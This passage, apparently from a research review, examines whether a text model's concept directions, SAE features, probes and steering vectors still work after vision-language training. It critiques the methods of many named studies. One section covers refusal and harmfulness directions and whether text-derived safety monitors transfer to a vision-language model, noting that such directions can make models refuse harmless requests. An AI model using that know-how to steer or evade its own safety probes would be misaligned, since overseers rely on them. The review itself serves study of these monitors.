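| Moved to another feature's place | 0 | 0.00% |
| New direction | 971 | 0.23% |

This gives a very different impression from the 20% figure. About 85,000 features count as adapted, but only 15,266 fall outside the "preserved" category here, so at least four-fifths of the "adapted" features must also be "preserved".

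The small number of new directions is partly a result of the method. The dictionary has a fixed number of features, so a new concept can appear only if an existing feature turns far enough to represent it. Features that never fire on the new data are free to be reused, but the reconstruction error does not move them. Vision training could therefore have added more than 971 directions, with too few features available to represent them all.

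Bricken and colleagues point out that rotating the whole representation could also make features look changed. The close alignment at text positions makes a large rotation unlikely in LLaVA-More, but a smaller one could still contribute to the apparent change. Researchers could remove it with Procrustes alignment before measuring the cosines.

### Images or wording

An SAE supplies directions without labels. To find out what each feature responds to, Naghashyar and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini up to five of the examples that most activated the feature and asked for a one-sentence description. They then tested whether the description could pick out other examples that activated the feature. The label for one feature in layer 16, "facing direction relations", scored 0.8 out of 1 on this test.

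The examples that activate a feature most strongly can make it look more consistent than it is. In Bricken and colleagues' baseline, one feature seemed to fire for the word "HATE", but its top examples also included "my" in a love poem and the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". Also, the labels for LLaVA-More come only from image questions, so they don't show what the same features responded to in Llama 3.1, where a feature labelled "above" may already have represented "above".

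Batra and colleagues tested how much the PaliGemma 2 features depend on the image by keeping the text fixed and changing the picture:

| Features | Another image from the test set | Grey image | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
| Safety | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
| Reading text | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

The falls in activation confirm, as the paper says, that the features depend on image content, but the spatial features kept about 92% of their activation with a plain grey image. Most of their activation must therefore come from something other than the picture's content, most likely the wording of the question. The neutral-prompt test does not rule this out, because a feature passed if it was even slightly active on one of five prompts.

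The features respond mainly to spatial language and somewhat to images, which is what we would expect if the VLM had reused Llama's or Gemma's existing concepts.

### Shift vectors between two VLMs

Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, describe changes in concepts as movements instead of rotations. They started with LLaVA, a VLM with Vicuna-1.5 7B as its language backbone, and fine-tuned it further on image descriptions that mention places, colours or sentiments. Because LLaVA can already process images, the experiment measures the effect of more multimodal training rather than the effect of adding vision to a language model.

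One study collected vectors for a word such as "dog" from the model's captions for many images and sorted them into 20 clusters. It treated each cluster's centre as a concept and described it with the vocabulary words that the unembedding scores highest for it. After fine-tuning on places, some concepts kept most of their words and gained a few about places, while others changed completely.

Let aₘ be the vector for example m before fine-tuning and bₘ the vector afterwards. The shift vector for a concept is the average movement of the examples in its cluster:

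shift = average of (bₘ − aₘ)

Adding this shift to the original centre usually brought it closer to the matching concept in the fine-tuned model, but the match was only partial. The improvement tended to be larger when the individual examples had moved in similar directions. According to the supplement to *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, the correlation between this consistency and the improvement was 0.58 for places, 0.65 for colours and 0.45 for sentiments.

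Some of this success follows from the definition. A cluster's centre is the average of its aₘ, so adding the shift gives

average of aₘ + average of (bₘ − aₘ) = average of bₘ

The shifted concept is the average new position of the same examples. If those examples still formed a cluster after fine-tuning, the match would be perfect even if they had moved irregularly. An imperfect match therefore means that fine-tuning regrouped some examples, which is a real change in the geometry.

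The supplement also reports that concepts moved further from their originals as training continued, but at different rates. For the word "dog", two clusters about hot dogs moved less than the others. Unequal movements like these change the distances between concepts, whereas a movement shared by every concept would have preserved their arrangement, as in the earlier four-word example. Computing shift vectors between Vicuna and LLaVA on sentences without images would show whether the concepts moved equally or unequally when the model first acquired vision.

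### A control without images

Naghashyar and colleagues changed three things at once. They went from a dictionary trained on Llama's general text to one trained on a different model, with different text, and with images in front of it. Bricken and colleagues' approach of introducing changes one at a time suggests how to separate them:

| Dictionary | Model | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 3.1 | General text |
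| New text | Llama 3.1 | VQAv2 questions without images |
| New model | LLaVA-More | The same questions without images |
| Images added | LLaVA-More | The same questions with images |

Each dictionary would start from the one above it and train for the same number of steps. Neither of the multimodal studies reports the two middle rows. The token sequences in those rows would have to match exactly. Repeating each step with several seeds would show how much turning to expect from noise.

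Features that turn between the first two rows are responding to the new questions. If features turn by more than the noise level between the second and third rows, that would mean vision-language training had changed how the model represents plain text. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the text alone could then show whether that change depended on images. Features that turn only in the last row would reflect visual information reaching the words through attention, which can happen even if the geometry for text inputs is unchanged.

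## Directions taken from the text model and used in the vision-language model

Comparing dictionaries can show how far a direction has turned, but not whether the old direction still works. To test that, researchers can extract a direction from the text-only model, add it to the VLM's internal vectors and check whether the output changes as intended:

new h = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is its strength. Steering is the causal counterpart of a transferred probe because it uses the text model's direction to introduce a concept rather than detect one.

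Probing and steering can give different results. A constant shift in the activations can make a transferred probe's threshold wrong, but the steering vector still points from non-animals to animals. Steering along a direction has no effect if the model doesn't use it, even if a probe can read it.

### Extracting a vector from 20 sentences

Gan and colleagues took vectors from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and added them at the same layers of PaliGemma2-3B, PaliGemma2-10B and Idefics3-8B, respectively. They worked with four broad concepts: spatial relations, counting, attributes and entities. For each concept, they used 20 short sentences with one word marked, such as "under" in "She put the book under the chair".

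They compared three ways of turning these sentences into a vector:

- Mean shift subtracts the average vector of the other words in the sentences from the average vector of the marked words.
- A linear probe learns to separate the marked words from the others, and its weights become the steering vector. Because 20 examples are too few for thousands of dimensions, Gan and colleagues first reduced the vectors to 10 dimensions.
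- The SAE method finds the features most active on the marked words, has OpenAI's o3-mini discard irrelevant ones, and averages the rest. Fewer than ten features per layer matched any one concept.

Mean shift and the probe can give very different directions from the same words. Suppose the marked words average (1, 1) and the others average (0, 0), but the first number varies widely within each group and the second hardly varies. The mean-shift vector is (1, 1). A good probe relies almost entirely on the second number, so its direction is close to (0, 1). If later layers respond only to the first number, adding the probe's direction has little effect, even though the probe separates the two groups well. A weak result from a probe vector is therefore not evidence that vision training moved the concept.

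### From yellow-orange to red

In the simplest experiment, Gan and colleagues gave PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image and added a "red" feature from a public SAE for Gemma 2 9B to the model's vectors at the image positions in layer 20. At a strength of about 25, the model still described the colour as yellow-orange. "Orange" became the most likely answer at around 50, and "red" beyond 75. Similar vectors changed the model's description of a green image to teal and then blue, and of a purple image to pink and then red.

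These directions clearly kept some of their meaning, since each one moved the answer towards the intended colour. In a post about the work, Gan and colleagues go further and argue that the vector changes how the model sees the image. The intermediate colours don't establish this. Suppose the model's scores for the next word are

- yellow: 4
- orange: 3 + 0.04α
- red: 0.09α

As the vector's strength increases, the highest-scoring answer changes from "yellow" to "orange" at 25 and to "red" at 60. This happens because the vector raises the score of "orange" about half as much as the score of "red". The answer would pass through orange whether the vector changed a representation of the image's colour or only made reddish words more likely. Asking the model to match the image to one of several coloured patches, labelled A to D, would help distinguish between these explanations.

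### Eleven more correct answers

Gan and colleagues then tested whether steering improves accuracy on CV-Bench, a set of questions about images. They chose the layer and strength on 500–600 questions and tested them on another 150. Their largest gain on spatial relations, from 76.0% to 83.3%, came from 11 more correct answers.

The table converts their results for spatial relations into numbers of answers, with the vector added only at text positions.

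| VLM | Correct without steering | SAE | Probe | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 114 of 150 | +9 | +2 | +11 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 119 of 150 | −1 | −3 | +6 |
| Idefics3-8B | 110 of 150 | +4 | +7 | +10 |

Mean shift improved results for all three models, while the probe vector made one model worse. Adding the mean-shift vector only at image positions was less effective, changing the number of correct answers by +4, −1 and +5. On counting questions, no method gained more than five correct answers, and mean shift gained at most four.

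A net gain of 11 correct answers is more convincing if steering introduced few new mistakes. If it corrected 11 answers and introduced no mistakes, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.001). If it corrected 21 and introduced 10, p would be about 0.07. Gan and colleagues report significance tests for two other datasets, but not for CV-Bench.

It is also unclear why the vector helps. The same vector is added for every question, so it contains no information about whether the cup is left or right of the plate. It might make the model give more weight to spatial relations, or it might reduce a general problem such as a bias toward answer A. A vector for attributes such as "red" and "beautiful" also improved PaliGemma2-3B's answers about spatial relations. Gan and colleagues suggest that this vector helps the model identify the objects, but the two vectors may also share an effect that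 has little to do with either concept. The 2025 version of the paper doesn't include a comparison with random vectors of the same length, which would show how much of the gain depends on the direction.

### Larger gains on other datasets

In a stricter test, Gan and colleagues applied the layers and strengths chosen on CV-Bench, unchanged, to five other datasets. They used 25 or 50 examples from each dataset to decide whether to steer text positions, image positions or both. Mean shift raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, SAE vectors by 6.0 and probe vectors by 3.9. The best of 30 written instructions, also chosen on CV-Bench, raised it by only 1.0.

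The average depends heavily on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple objects to count. Mean shift raised accuracy by 19.6 points there and by about 4.5 on the other four datasets. On CLEVR, Idefics3's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%, or about 154 more correct answers out of 450. This gain is far too large to be chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 39 points.

Such a large jump suggests that Idefics3 could already count these objects but often failed to give the right answer. Without steering, it scored higher on Super-CLEVR (66.5%), which has more complex scenes, than on CLEVR. Some of its CLEVR answers may have been in the wrong form. The prompt asked for only a number, and the counting vector came from number words such as "three" and "five", so adding the vector may have encouraged the model to answer with a number. Checking how many of the original mistakes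 were not numbers would test this.

Results on spatial relations varied more. On What'sUp-A, a set of photographs of pairs of household objects, the probe vector raised PaliGemma2-3B's score by 15.8 points, and the mean-shift vector raised it by 12.7. Neither vector helped Idefics3. The best method therefore depends on the model and dataset, even for the same concept.

### Reasoning vectors and a random control

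*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) adds two comparisons that Gan and colleagues did not make. It compares the text model's vector with random vectors and with a vector extracted from the VLM itself. The second is like comparing a transferred probe with a refitted one.

The study begins with questions that the source model can answer correctly. The model reads each question and answer twice, once with its own written reasoning in between and once without. A reasoning vector is the average difference this makes at the words of the answer:

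r = average of [h(answer, with reasoning) − h(answer, without reasoning)]

The researchers add this vector at one layer while the VLM writes its response. They choose the layer using 100 training examples and keep the strength at 1. The matched pairs are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and InternLM2.5-7B-Chat with InternVL2.5-8B. The scores in the following table are averages over six benchmarks, three text-only and three with images. All the vectors in the table come from text.

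| Vector added | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 67.8% |
| Random, same length | 66.4% | 66.1% |
| From the VLM | 67.5% | 68.3% |
| From the text model | 68.3% | 69.0% |

Across both models, the text model's reasoning vector improved accuracy by 1.45 points (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 2.45). Random vectors didn't help, and one lowered InternVL2.5's score on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, from 65.6% to 58.4%. The reasoning vector raised it to 67.1%, so the vector's direction matters. The comparison slightly favours the reasoning vector, because the random vector is added at the layer where the reasoning vector worked best. A fairer test would try several random vectors, each at the layer where it works best.

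Most of the individual gains are small. The largest is on StrategyQA, where Qwen2.5-VL gained 4.9 points, or about 34 answers out of 687. On the image benchmarks, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.3 points. Qwen2.5-VL gained 1.6 points on MathVision, a set of maths problems with diagrams, which is five answers out of 304.

The text model's vector also beat the VLM's own by 0.75 points on average (0.15 to 1.35). The paper suggests that vision training reorganised the VLM's reasoning directions and made them harder to extract. However, each vector came from its source model's own written reasoning, and only on questions that model had answered correctly. If the text model writes clearer reasoning, its vector could be better for that reason alone. Giving both models the same questions and the same reasoning would remove this confound.

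The choice of source also affects the size of the rotation. At matching layers, the text model's and VLM's vectors for maths problems had an average cosine of 0.87 (about 30 degrees) in the InternVL2.5 pair and 0.53 (about 58 degrees) in the Qwen2.5 pair. Differences between the reasoning texts and random variation between samples of questions may account for some of each angle.

### A vector can work after its concept has moved

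The Qwen2.5 result shows that a successful steering vector proves little about geometry. As with a transferred probe, a rotation multiplies the vector's useful component by the cosine of the angle. At 58 degrees, that component is still 53% of the vector's length, and making the vector 1.9 times as long restores the full effect. The perpendicular component is 1.6 times as large as the useful one, but it may do little harm if the model barely responds to movement in that direction. Gan and colleagues searched over steering strengths for each model and task, so a direction could have rotated a long way without noticeably changing their accuracies.

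A vector can also produce the intended behaviour through a different mechanism from the one intended. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) extracted one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. Adding either one could make text-only models refuse harmless requests, although the harmfulness direction was much less effective in Qwen2 and Llama 2. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1. On another task, designed to separate the two directions, adding them had opposite effects. A researcher who tests only whether a model refuses could easily mistake one direction for the other.

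Studies within single models also find vectors that work even though they point away from the usual direction. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) extracted emotion vectors from text in Qwen3-VL and added them at image positions. These vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.24 with vectors extracted from images of faces, yet they raised the probability of the intended emotion almost as much as the image vectors did.

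Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, tested transfer in both directions. They used three models that can write text and generate images with the same weights: UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid. Each vector came from 100 pairs of sentences or edited pictures that differed in one attribute, such as happy or sad. The researchers then measured recovery:

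recovery = effect of a vector from the other medium / effect of a vector from the same medium

In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors recovered 84% of the effect on images, and image vectors recovered 74% of the effect on text. Some vectors also had sensible effects that their source could not show directly. For example, a vector for formal language made UniAR draw people in more formal clothes.

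Across all three models, emotion had a recovery of 0.95 both from text to images and from images to text. Size transferred well from text to images (1.12) but poorly from images to text (0.32). Left versus right almost completely failed to transfer (0.08 and 0.01), but it seldom worked even in the medium it came from, so this failure is weak evidence about transfer. It also does not contradict Gan and colleagues' gains on spatial questions, because their vector represents spatial words in general and does not favour left over right.

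In Emu3.5, text and image vectors were nearly perpendicular for every concept except colour, and no cosine exceeded 0.24. Text vectors still steered its images slightly better than image vectors did, with an average recovery of 1.10. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mostly to weak image vectors, which could also explain the low cosines. Across all the models, concepts and layer ranges compared, the correlation between cosine and recovery was 0.38. Transfer is therefore somewhat more likely when the directions are similar, but the correlation is too weak for either measurement to replace the other.

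These results show that a shared direction can control text and images within one finished model. They do not compare that model with an earlier text-only version, so they cannot establish whether the direction survived from it.

A more informative test for a matched pair would add the same vector to both models at several strengths, using identical text prompts. If the text model switches from "yellow" to "red" at a strength of 40 and the VLM switches at 80, the direction still works in the VLM but has about half the effect. The concept's direction may have rotated, or later layers may give the concept less weight. Comparing the text model's vector with one extracted from the VLM using the same sentences would help distinguish these explanations.

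### Truthfulness, harmfulness and refusal

If a text model's direction for "red" also steers the VLM built from it, that is only weak evidence that a safety monitor from the text model would still work on the VLM. The same training can affect the directions for different concepts very differently. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that the base model's truthfulness probe still worked on the post-trained model, but the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with the post-trained model's refusal direction and generally failed to steer that model.

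Base models refuse far less often than tuned ones, so tuning may largely create refusal. However, the paper also cites earlier work in which the tuned model's refusal direction steered the base model. A developer who wants to reuse a refusal direction in a VLM should therefore take it from the exact text model the VLM started from, not from an earlier base version.

The closest evidence for VLMs comes from *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Mancini and Sebe, 2026), which reports that refusal directions from text also work for images and video, although the effect depends on the layer, the strength of the intervention and how well the model aligns the different kinds of input. The directions come "directly from the LLM backbone", which could mean the original text model or the language part of the finished VLM. Only directions from the original text model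 would test whether a direction survived vision training.

*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) estimated a separate refusal direction for each type of input to multimodal models. The text direction largely matched the others, both in the later layers where refusal directions had become stable and at the final layer. The paper compared this similarity with that of random vectors, which would be almost perpendicular. This is a weak baseline because directions for different concepts in the same model can also be similar. Directions for unrelated behaviours, estimated from the same inputs, would be a better baseline.

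No published study seems to have trained a truthfulness or harmfulness probe on a text-only model and applied it unchanged to the VLM built from that model. With few new tools, researchers could run a probe like those Tsatsos used for harmful requests on both models with identical text, then on the VLM with an unrelated image before each request, and finally on the VLM with the request itself in the image. Every run should keep the text model's threshold for flagging requests, so that a constant shift in the probe's scores would show up.

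## How image inputs meet the text model's concepts

Even if every text direction is intact, a language model might receive a photograph of a dog as a vector far from any that the word "dog" produces, and still describe the dog correctly. This is easiest to study in frozen language models, because their text directions are fixed and only the position of the image vectors is unknown.

### From GPT-J to Gemma 2

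Merullo and colleagues built LiMBeR, a linear map from an image encoder into frozen GPT-J. They tested it with CLIP, BEIT, and NF-ResNet-50, the last of which was trained on category labels from WordNet. NF-ResNet-50 conveyed exact categories, such as hippo or elephant, better than BEIT did, but both conveyed visual properties such as size equally well.

Captions show what GPT-J could recover from an image by its last layer, but not where in the network the image vectors began to resemble words. They can also overstate how much information about the image reached GPT-J. Merullo and colleagues note that once GPT-J has written "the beach", it may add "building a sandcastle" just because the two phrases often occur together.

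Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, examined such a model layer by layer. They connected CLIP to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B through one linear layer, which supplied 256 vectors per image. They trained only that layer, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 instruction examples. The resulting VLM works, but not very well, scoring 39.6% on GQA compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5, a larger model whose language weights were also trained.

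Because Gemma stays frozen, existing SAEs for its text vectors still apply. (They come from the base version of Gemma 2 2B, but Venhoff and colleagues also ran them on text in the chat version, so any mismatch affects both.) At each layer, they measured three things at the image positions:

- the average squared error when the SAE rebuilds an image vector
- the share of the dictionary's features that are active
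- how often one of the three strongest features has a description that matches something in the image, according to GPT-4o

The last measure excluded features that fired on more than 5% of the images and features common in ordinary text. The comparison used text-only prompts that gave the same information.

All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the text dictionary reconstructed image vectors poorly and needed more features to do it. By the middle-to-late layers, the error and the number of active features had fallen, and the match rate had risen steeply. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image vectors don't fit Gemma's early layers and only gradually align with its language features.

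Reconstruction error is weak evidence of whether image inputs use the text model's concepts, because image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions inside the same model. This separation is called the modality gap. Suppose the text vector for "dog" is (3, 0), where the first number is the animal direction, and a dog photograph gives (3, 4), where the second number is 4 for every photograph. A text dictionary with only the animal direction reconstructs the photograph as (3, 0). The squared error is 16, even though the animal feature has exactly the right activation.

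This problem affects the match rate less, because the animal feature would still fire and the 5% rule would remove any feature that fires on every image. But a shared offset can also push a relevant feature below its activation threshold. Venhoff and colleagues applied the dictionaries to the unmodified image vectors. Subtracting the average image vector from each one and adding the average text vector first would have shown how much of the early mismatch was a constant shift.

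### Birds without the word "bird"

A model's behaviour can show that images reach a concept even when their vectors don't appear to match a text dictionary. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the kind of category knowledge that TaxonomiGQA examines. The study trained only a connector between DINOv2 and two Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. DINOv2 was trained without text, so it can't have learned which animals people call birds.

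The data were 17,336 photographs of 1,216 kinds of object, grouped under 53 hypernyms. Every question had the form "Is there a koala in this image?" In some versions, Xu and colleagues removed some of the hypernym questions from training. In the strictest version they removed all of them, so the connector was trained on questions about koalas and sparrows but never on questions about animals or birds. They then used new photographs to test the model on the removed hypernyms.

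They first checked that the language models could answer text questions about category membership, such as "Is it true that a koala is a type of animal?" They measured macro F1, here the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". About 88% of the 16,903 questions have the answer "no", so a model that always answers "no" gets an F1 of about 94 for "no" and 0 for "yes", which gives a macro F1 of roughly 47.

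| Text-only check | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Always the more common answer | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.5 |

With photographs, the VLMs identified hypernyms at rates above chance even in the strictest version. The knowledge that sparrows are birds must have come from the language model, since neither the encoder nor the connector had any other source for the word. Replacing DINOv2 with SigLIP, which learned from captions, made no significant difference (p = 0.45).

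Xu and colleagues also trained connectors for randomly initialised copies of the language models, and these connectors still identified the trained categories in new photographs with very high F1. A connector can evidently learn which pictures should get a "yes" without linguistic knowledge, so high scores on the trained categories do not show that a model is using such knowledge.

Another experiment shuffled which photographs were paired with which words. When the shuffling crossed categories, so that "cardinal" was paired with pictures of hummus and "parrot" with pictures of bandages, the models did no better than chance on hypernyms. If the language model had simply applied the rule that cardinals are birds, it should have identified the pictures of hummus as containing a bird. The models still generalised to "bird" when the shuffling stayed within a category, with "cardinal" paired with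 eagles and "parrot" with pheasants.

Concept geometry may explain this. Park and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the vectors for all kinds of bird share a bird component. If DINOv2 puts photographs of birds in one cluster, the connector can move the whole cluster towards that component, and swapping names within the cluster makes no difference. Photographs of hummus and bandages don't share a cluster that the connector could move. It might then learn the right answer for each picture without producing anything that Qwen3 processes like the word "cardinal". This explanation is a guess, because F1 scores measure answers, not vectors.

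### Images skip the early layers

Most VLMs also train the language weights, which lets the language model adapt to the image vectors. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) used two interventions to study where this adaptation occurs in seven VLMs.

Layer skipping copied the image vectors from one layer to a later one, so that the layers between did not process them, and blocked attention from text positions to image positions in that range. Attention knockout only blocked the attention, by setting those attention scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. With knockout, the image vectors still changed from layer to layer, but text positions could not attend to them.

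Skipping the first six layers left average performance on six image benchmarks above 90% of normal. Skipping five layers in the middle reduced performance the most, and skipping layers at the end made no difference. But when Palacios and colleagues skipped just a few early layers for text-only tasks, performance fell almost to chance. This is probably because early layers assemble words and phrases from pieces of words, a step that image vectors don't need.

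The two interventions gave similar results in LLaVA-1.5 but not in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, which is built on Qwen3. Blocking attention in about layers 6 to 12 of OneVision did little harm, but skipping those layers did a lot. These layers therefore seem to process the image before the text tokens attend to it.

Palacios and colleagues examined the vector at the last position of the prompt to find the layers where the picture's meaning becomes available. They gave the models ten-way classification questions and changed which letter went with which class, so that "A" might mean dog in one question and cat in another. In the middle layers, about 90% of a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class. In later layers, this share fell below 40% as the vectors regrouped by answer letter.

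Linear probes for the answers to other multiple-choice questions reached roughly the full model's accuracy at about the same depth, then levelled off. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to a middle-layer vector, reached that accuracy only in later layers. The answer was therefore linearly readable well before it took the form of an output word.

| Model | Layers | Skipping hurts most | Same-class neighbours peak | Linear probe levels off | Image and caption agree best |
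|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | around 8 | 12 | around 14 | 6–13 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32 | around 12 | 16 | around 16 | 8–13 |
| OneVision-1.5-4B | 36 | around 16 | 20 | around 20 | 16–22 |

### Pictures and captions with the same neighbours

The last column comes from a geometric comparison. Palacios and colleagues took questions about images and made a second version of each in which a caption replaced the image. They then checked whether prompts that were close together in one version were also close in the other:

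Δ(image → text) = (2/N²) Σ rᵢ

Each prompt i of the N prompts has a nearest neighbour among the image versions, and rᵢ is that neighbour's rank among the caption versions. If every prompt has the same nearest neighbour in both sets, every rank is 1 and Δ is close to 0. If the two arrangements are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. Δ can also be computed from text to image, which can give a different value.

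Instruction tuning brought the two versions much closer together in the middle layers, with Δ falling by at least 85% in layers 6–16 of LLaVA. In later layers, particularly in OneVision, the caption vectors predicted the neighbours of the image vectors better than the reverse. Palacios and colleagues take this to mean that text remained the more informative input.

Δ uses only ranks within each set, so shifting or rotating all the image vectors doesn't change it. A low value means that the pictures relate to one another much as the captions do, but the dog pictures might still lie along a different direction from the dog captions. Both versions of a prompt end with the same question, so two prompts that ask about colour could be neighbours in both sets whatever the pictures show. A comparison with mismatched captions would help test for this. But the prompts shared this wording before tuning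 too, so it doesn't easily explain the improvement.

Palacios and colleagues next trained only the middle layers of the language model, together with the connector and, for OneVision, the image encoder. LLaVA reached 98.9% of the fully tuned model's average score when they trained layers 6–16, and 93.7% when they trained the other 21 layers instead. OneVision reached 100.4% with layers 8–25 trained and 98.0% with the rest trained. The middle layers' advantage tended to be larger on benchmarks that are hard to answer without the picture.

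This result gives more reason to doubt that comparing embedding and unembedding matrices can show whether concept geometry was preserved. A LLaVA model tuned only in layers 6–16 has the same two matrices as Vicuna, so the RSA that Qin and colleagues used would give 1, indicating no change, even though training had altered eleven layers.

The middle layers also matter when the language weights stay fixed. Palacios and colleagues report that Meta swapped the chat version of the language model into Llama 3.2 Vision 90B during post-training but again trained only the vision parts. When the researchers selectively switched on the model's cross-attention layers, the middle ones again had the greatest advantage on tasks that depend on the picture.

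### Image directions and word directions

Steering can show whether pictures and words share directions, which Δ can't. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) used steering on LLaVA-NeXT 7B, whose language model started as Vicuna 7B.

The first experiment trained linear probes to identify which of 1,000 ImageNet classes a photograph belonged to, using the average vector over its image positions. The probes did about as well as classifiers trained directly on the outputs of self-supervised image encoders. This is good evidence that the classes are linearly readable inside the language model, but CLIP could have supplied all of that information. Running the same probe on the connector's output would show whether the language model had added any.

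Rajaram and colleagues then subtracted the average vector for one class from the average for another and added the difference at every image position. This changed the model's descriptions as intended, though the rest of the picture also affected them. With a "pizza" vector, the model described a photograph of hay bales on a farm as a picnic. Steering worked best in the early to middle layers.

Two kinds of vectors from text steered no better than random vectors. One was the difference between the two class names' unembedding vectors, and the other was the difference between their internal vectors at the steering layer.

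Either the class directions for images differ from those for words, or the vectors came from the wrong layer. A constant offset can't explain this failure, because it cancels in the subtractions. Rajaram and colleagues favour the second explanation. Text-like features become more common at image positions in later layers, but by then the model no longer uses those positions. When they set all image vectors to zero after layer 12, the descriptions stayed almost as coherent as before.

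Coherence is a lenient test because a fluent description of the wrong object could pass it. But Palacios and colleagues measured accuracy in LLaVA-1.5 and also found that the image positions stopped affecting it well before the final layer.

To compare image and text features more broadly, Rajaram and colleagues trained SAEs on a mixture of both kinds of vector. Human raters judged whether the pictures that activated each feature matched the text that activated it. Features with matching meanings became more common from layer 8 to layer 24, although the raters saw only 25 features per layer. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) includes an analysis of LLaVA-1.5 that it describes as preliminary. For most of the ImageNet classes it examined, some of the same features were among the most active for both the pictures and the text.

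These results seem to conflict with those of Gan and colleagues, who changed colour answers by adding text features at image positions. But the two studies used different models and tasks. Gan and colleagues tested colours, which are broad properties, with one-word answers, whereas Rajaram and colleagues tried to turn one specific kind of object into another in a long description. A text direction could work for colours and fail for ImageNet classes in the same model, but neither study tested both.

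### Where the gap comes from

Ordinary VLM training does not require image vectors to lie near word vectors. The connector only has to produce vectors that lead the language model to predict the right next word, and many positions in the space could do that. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work that found that image vectors enter the language model nearly at right angles to the text embeddings.

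Shanbhag and colleagues propose that the gap arises partly because image vectors contain more meaning at the start. In PaliGemma 3B, the nearest neighbours of a word's starting vector were mostly variants of the same word. The nearest neighbours of an image patch, such as a blueberry in a bowl of fruit or a dog's eye, were patches that already showed related things. This difference makes sense because an image vector has passed through a vision encoder, while a word's starting vector is simply looked up in a table. The proposal also fits the finding that images can skip the early layers.

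Shanbhag and colleagues' other evidence is less convincing. They conclude that early layers hardly transform image vectors, because the vectors had a high cosine similarity from one layer to the next throughout the first ten layers. But a vector that turns by 10 degrees at each layer has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the previous layer's vector, and after nine layers it could be at right angles to its original direction.

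Replacing the image vectors in layers 15–17 with those from layers 2–4 barely changed the output, with a KL divergence of 0.20, compared with 34.23 for the same replacement with text vectors. This could mean that the image vectors had stayed the same between those layers, or equally that the last layers make little use of the image positions, as in LLaVA-NeXT.

The attention results have a similar problem. Each image position received far less attention than each text position, and Shanbhag and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model delays using the image. But PaliGemma has 1,024 image positions here, so an average of 0.0005 per position would still total about half of all attention. At the reported peak average of 0.0013, the total would exceed 100%, so that average must cover fewer positions or use another scale.

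In the most direct test, Shanbhag and colleagues picked eight words from each caption, found the image vector closest to each word, and replaced it with the word's own vector. Attention to those positions rose. They argue that the meaning stayed the same, so the model must have given the words more attention because they needed more processing. However, each inserted word also appeared in the caption, and language models often have attention heads that attend to earlier copies of a word. Inserting synonyms that don't occur in the caption would avoid this problem.

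The experiments used only 100–200 examples, and Shanbhag and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain a model to test their explanation. A difference in processing stage is also distinct from a separation in space, because image vectors could resemble fully processed words and still all be shifted in the same direction.

### Why a text probe can fail on a picture

Suppose a probe trained on text separates animals from other things, but fails on photographs. The image vectors may contain the concept anyway. One can write an image vector as h = μ + c, where μ is the average over all images and c is what distinguishes this one. The probe's score is then

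w · h + b = w · μ + w · c + b

The term w · μ is the same for every picture. If the score is +2 for the word "dog" and −2 for "table", but −3 for a picture of a dog and −7 for a picture of a table, the probe classifies both pictures as "not an animal". The dog still scores 4 higher than the table, so the AUC is still 1. The probe failed in the same way on the shifted words in the earlier four-word example.

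Centring tests for such an offset by subtracting the average image vector, adding the average text vector and applying the probe unchanged. If the average text score is 0, the pictures now get +2 and −2. The averages have to come from balanced sets, because if 90% of the images show animals, subtracting their average also removes much of the animal direction. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, subtracted a global average from the average for each colour or shape. Another option is to subtract the vectors for a plain grey image. The image contains no object, but its vectors may differ from those for real photographs in other ways.

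If centring doesn't help, the probe may have been trained on the wrong layer. *LatentLens* (2026) compares image vectors with the vectors of words in context and reports accurate matches at every layer, such as "large tower with clocks" for a patch of a church tower. According to Shanbhag and colleagues, *LatentLens* also found that image vectors entering the language model are more similar to text vectors from later layers than to those from early ones. A probe trained on text at layer 12 might therefore work on image vectors at layer 2, even when a probe trained on text at layer 2 fails.

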